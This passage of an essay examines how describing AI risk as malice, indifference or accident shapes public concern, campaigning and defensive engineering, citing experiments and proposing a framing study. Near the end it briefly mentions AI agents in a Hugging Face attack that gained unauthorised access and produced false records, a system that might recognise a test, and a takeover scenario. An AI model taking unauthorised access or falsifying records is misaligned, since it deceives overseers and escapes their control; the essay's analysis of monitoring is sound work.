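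These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that a frightening headline pushes ordinary worries out of a reader's mind. They don't show what happens after years of such headlines, or whether the headlines affect which problems governments and funders choose to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human-like, makes this point and presents the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented harms.

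Part of the complaint is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds further gaps in this argument, since the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment wouldn't necessarily mean less concern about bias or lost jobs.

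The warnings do seem to have attracted at least some of the money, though. Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to found the companies now building the technology. If he is right, the best-documented effect of the warnings on a powerful audience is the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted. A founder who hears that superintelligence could arrive soon and destroy everyone may conclude that he should build it first.

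Hoes and Gilardi compared topics rather than motives, so their experiments can't show whether readers would respond differently to a machine that hates people, one that ignores them and one that goes wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that human-like descriptions may make imagined minds more vivid, but says that their specific effect "requires further empirical investigation".

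An experiment could separate the effects of the three framings by describing the same catastrophe to everyone, with the same probability and number of deaths, and changing only the explanation of why the AI caused it. The differences might be small. If they were about half the size of the headlines' effect, and answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, each version would need about 1,000 readers for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Readers should also answer questions about policy, because a framing could raise fear without raising support for inspections. It could also increase support for punishing developers, which might not make anyone safer.

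### Enemies, compromise and misplaced suspicion

Campaigners have had to choose their language without such evidence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that direct talk of extinction won't build the popular movement that AI safety needs. Geoffrey Miller wants campaigners to shame AI developers, which would give people somebody to blame. An enemy would plausibly attract supporters and keep them active, since people can boycott a company or protest outside its offices more easily than they can act against a training process.

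The framing could hurt the campaigners when they want an agreement. An AI treaty needs governments to consent and the companies that understand the systems to cooperate. People who think a company serves evil will probably take its offer of inspections as a trick, and the devil shift would make them even more suspicious. But condemnation doesn't always prevent a bargain. British abolitionists denounced slavery as a sin, and in 1833 Parliament ended it in most of the empire with a law that paid the slave owners £20 million. The law passed even though many abolitionists hated the payment, which went to the wrong people.

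An imagined enemy can also lead people to guard against the wrong thing. Billet says that fear of accepting the Mark of the Beast has undermined vaccination against COVID-19. People who refused the vaccine for this reason were guarding against a deceiver, which left them less protected from a virus that had no intentions.

Engineers who expected malice from AI could make a similar mistake. A monitor that searched the agents' messages in the Hugging Face attack for hatred of humans would probably have found very little, but one that looked for unauthorised access and false records would have found plenty.

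The other framings can mislead defenders too. Someone who hears that AI is indifferent may picture a machine that ignores people even when they stand in its way, and someone who hears only about accidents may test a system as though it couldn't recognise the test. Careful writers qualify these framings, but Landau-Taylor's account of how doom stories spread suggests that many listeners never hear the qualifications. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI takeover, had to add a note in 2025 explaining that 2027 was only the team's single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Readers who miss a qualification about the date in the title can easily miss one about whether the AI is hostile.
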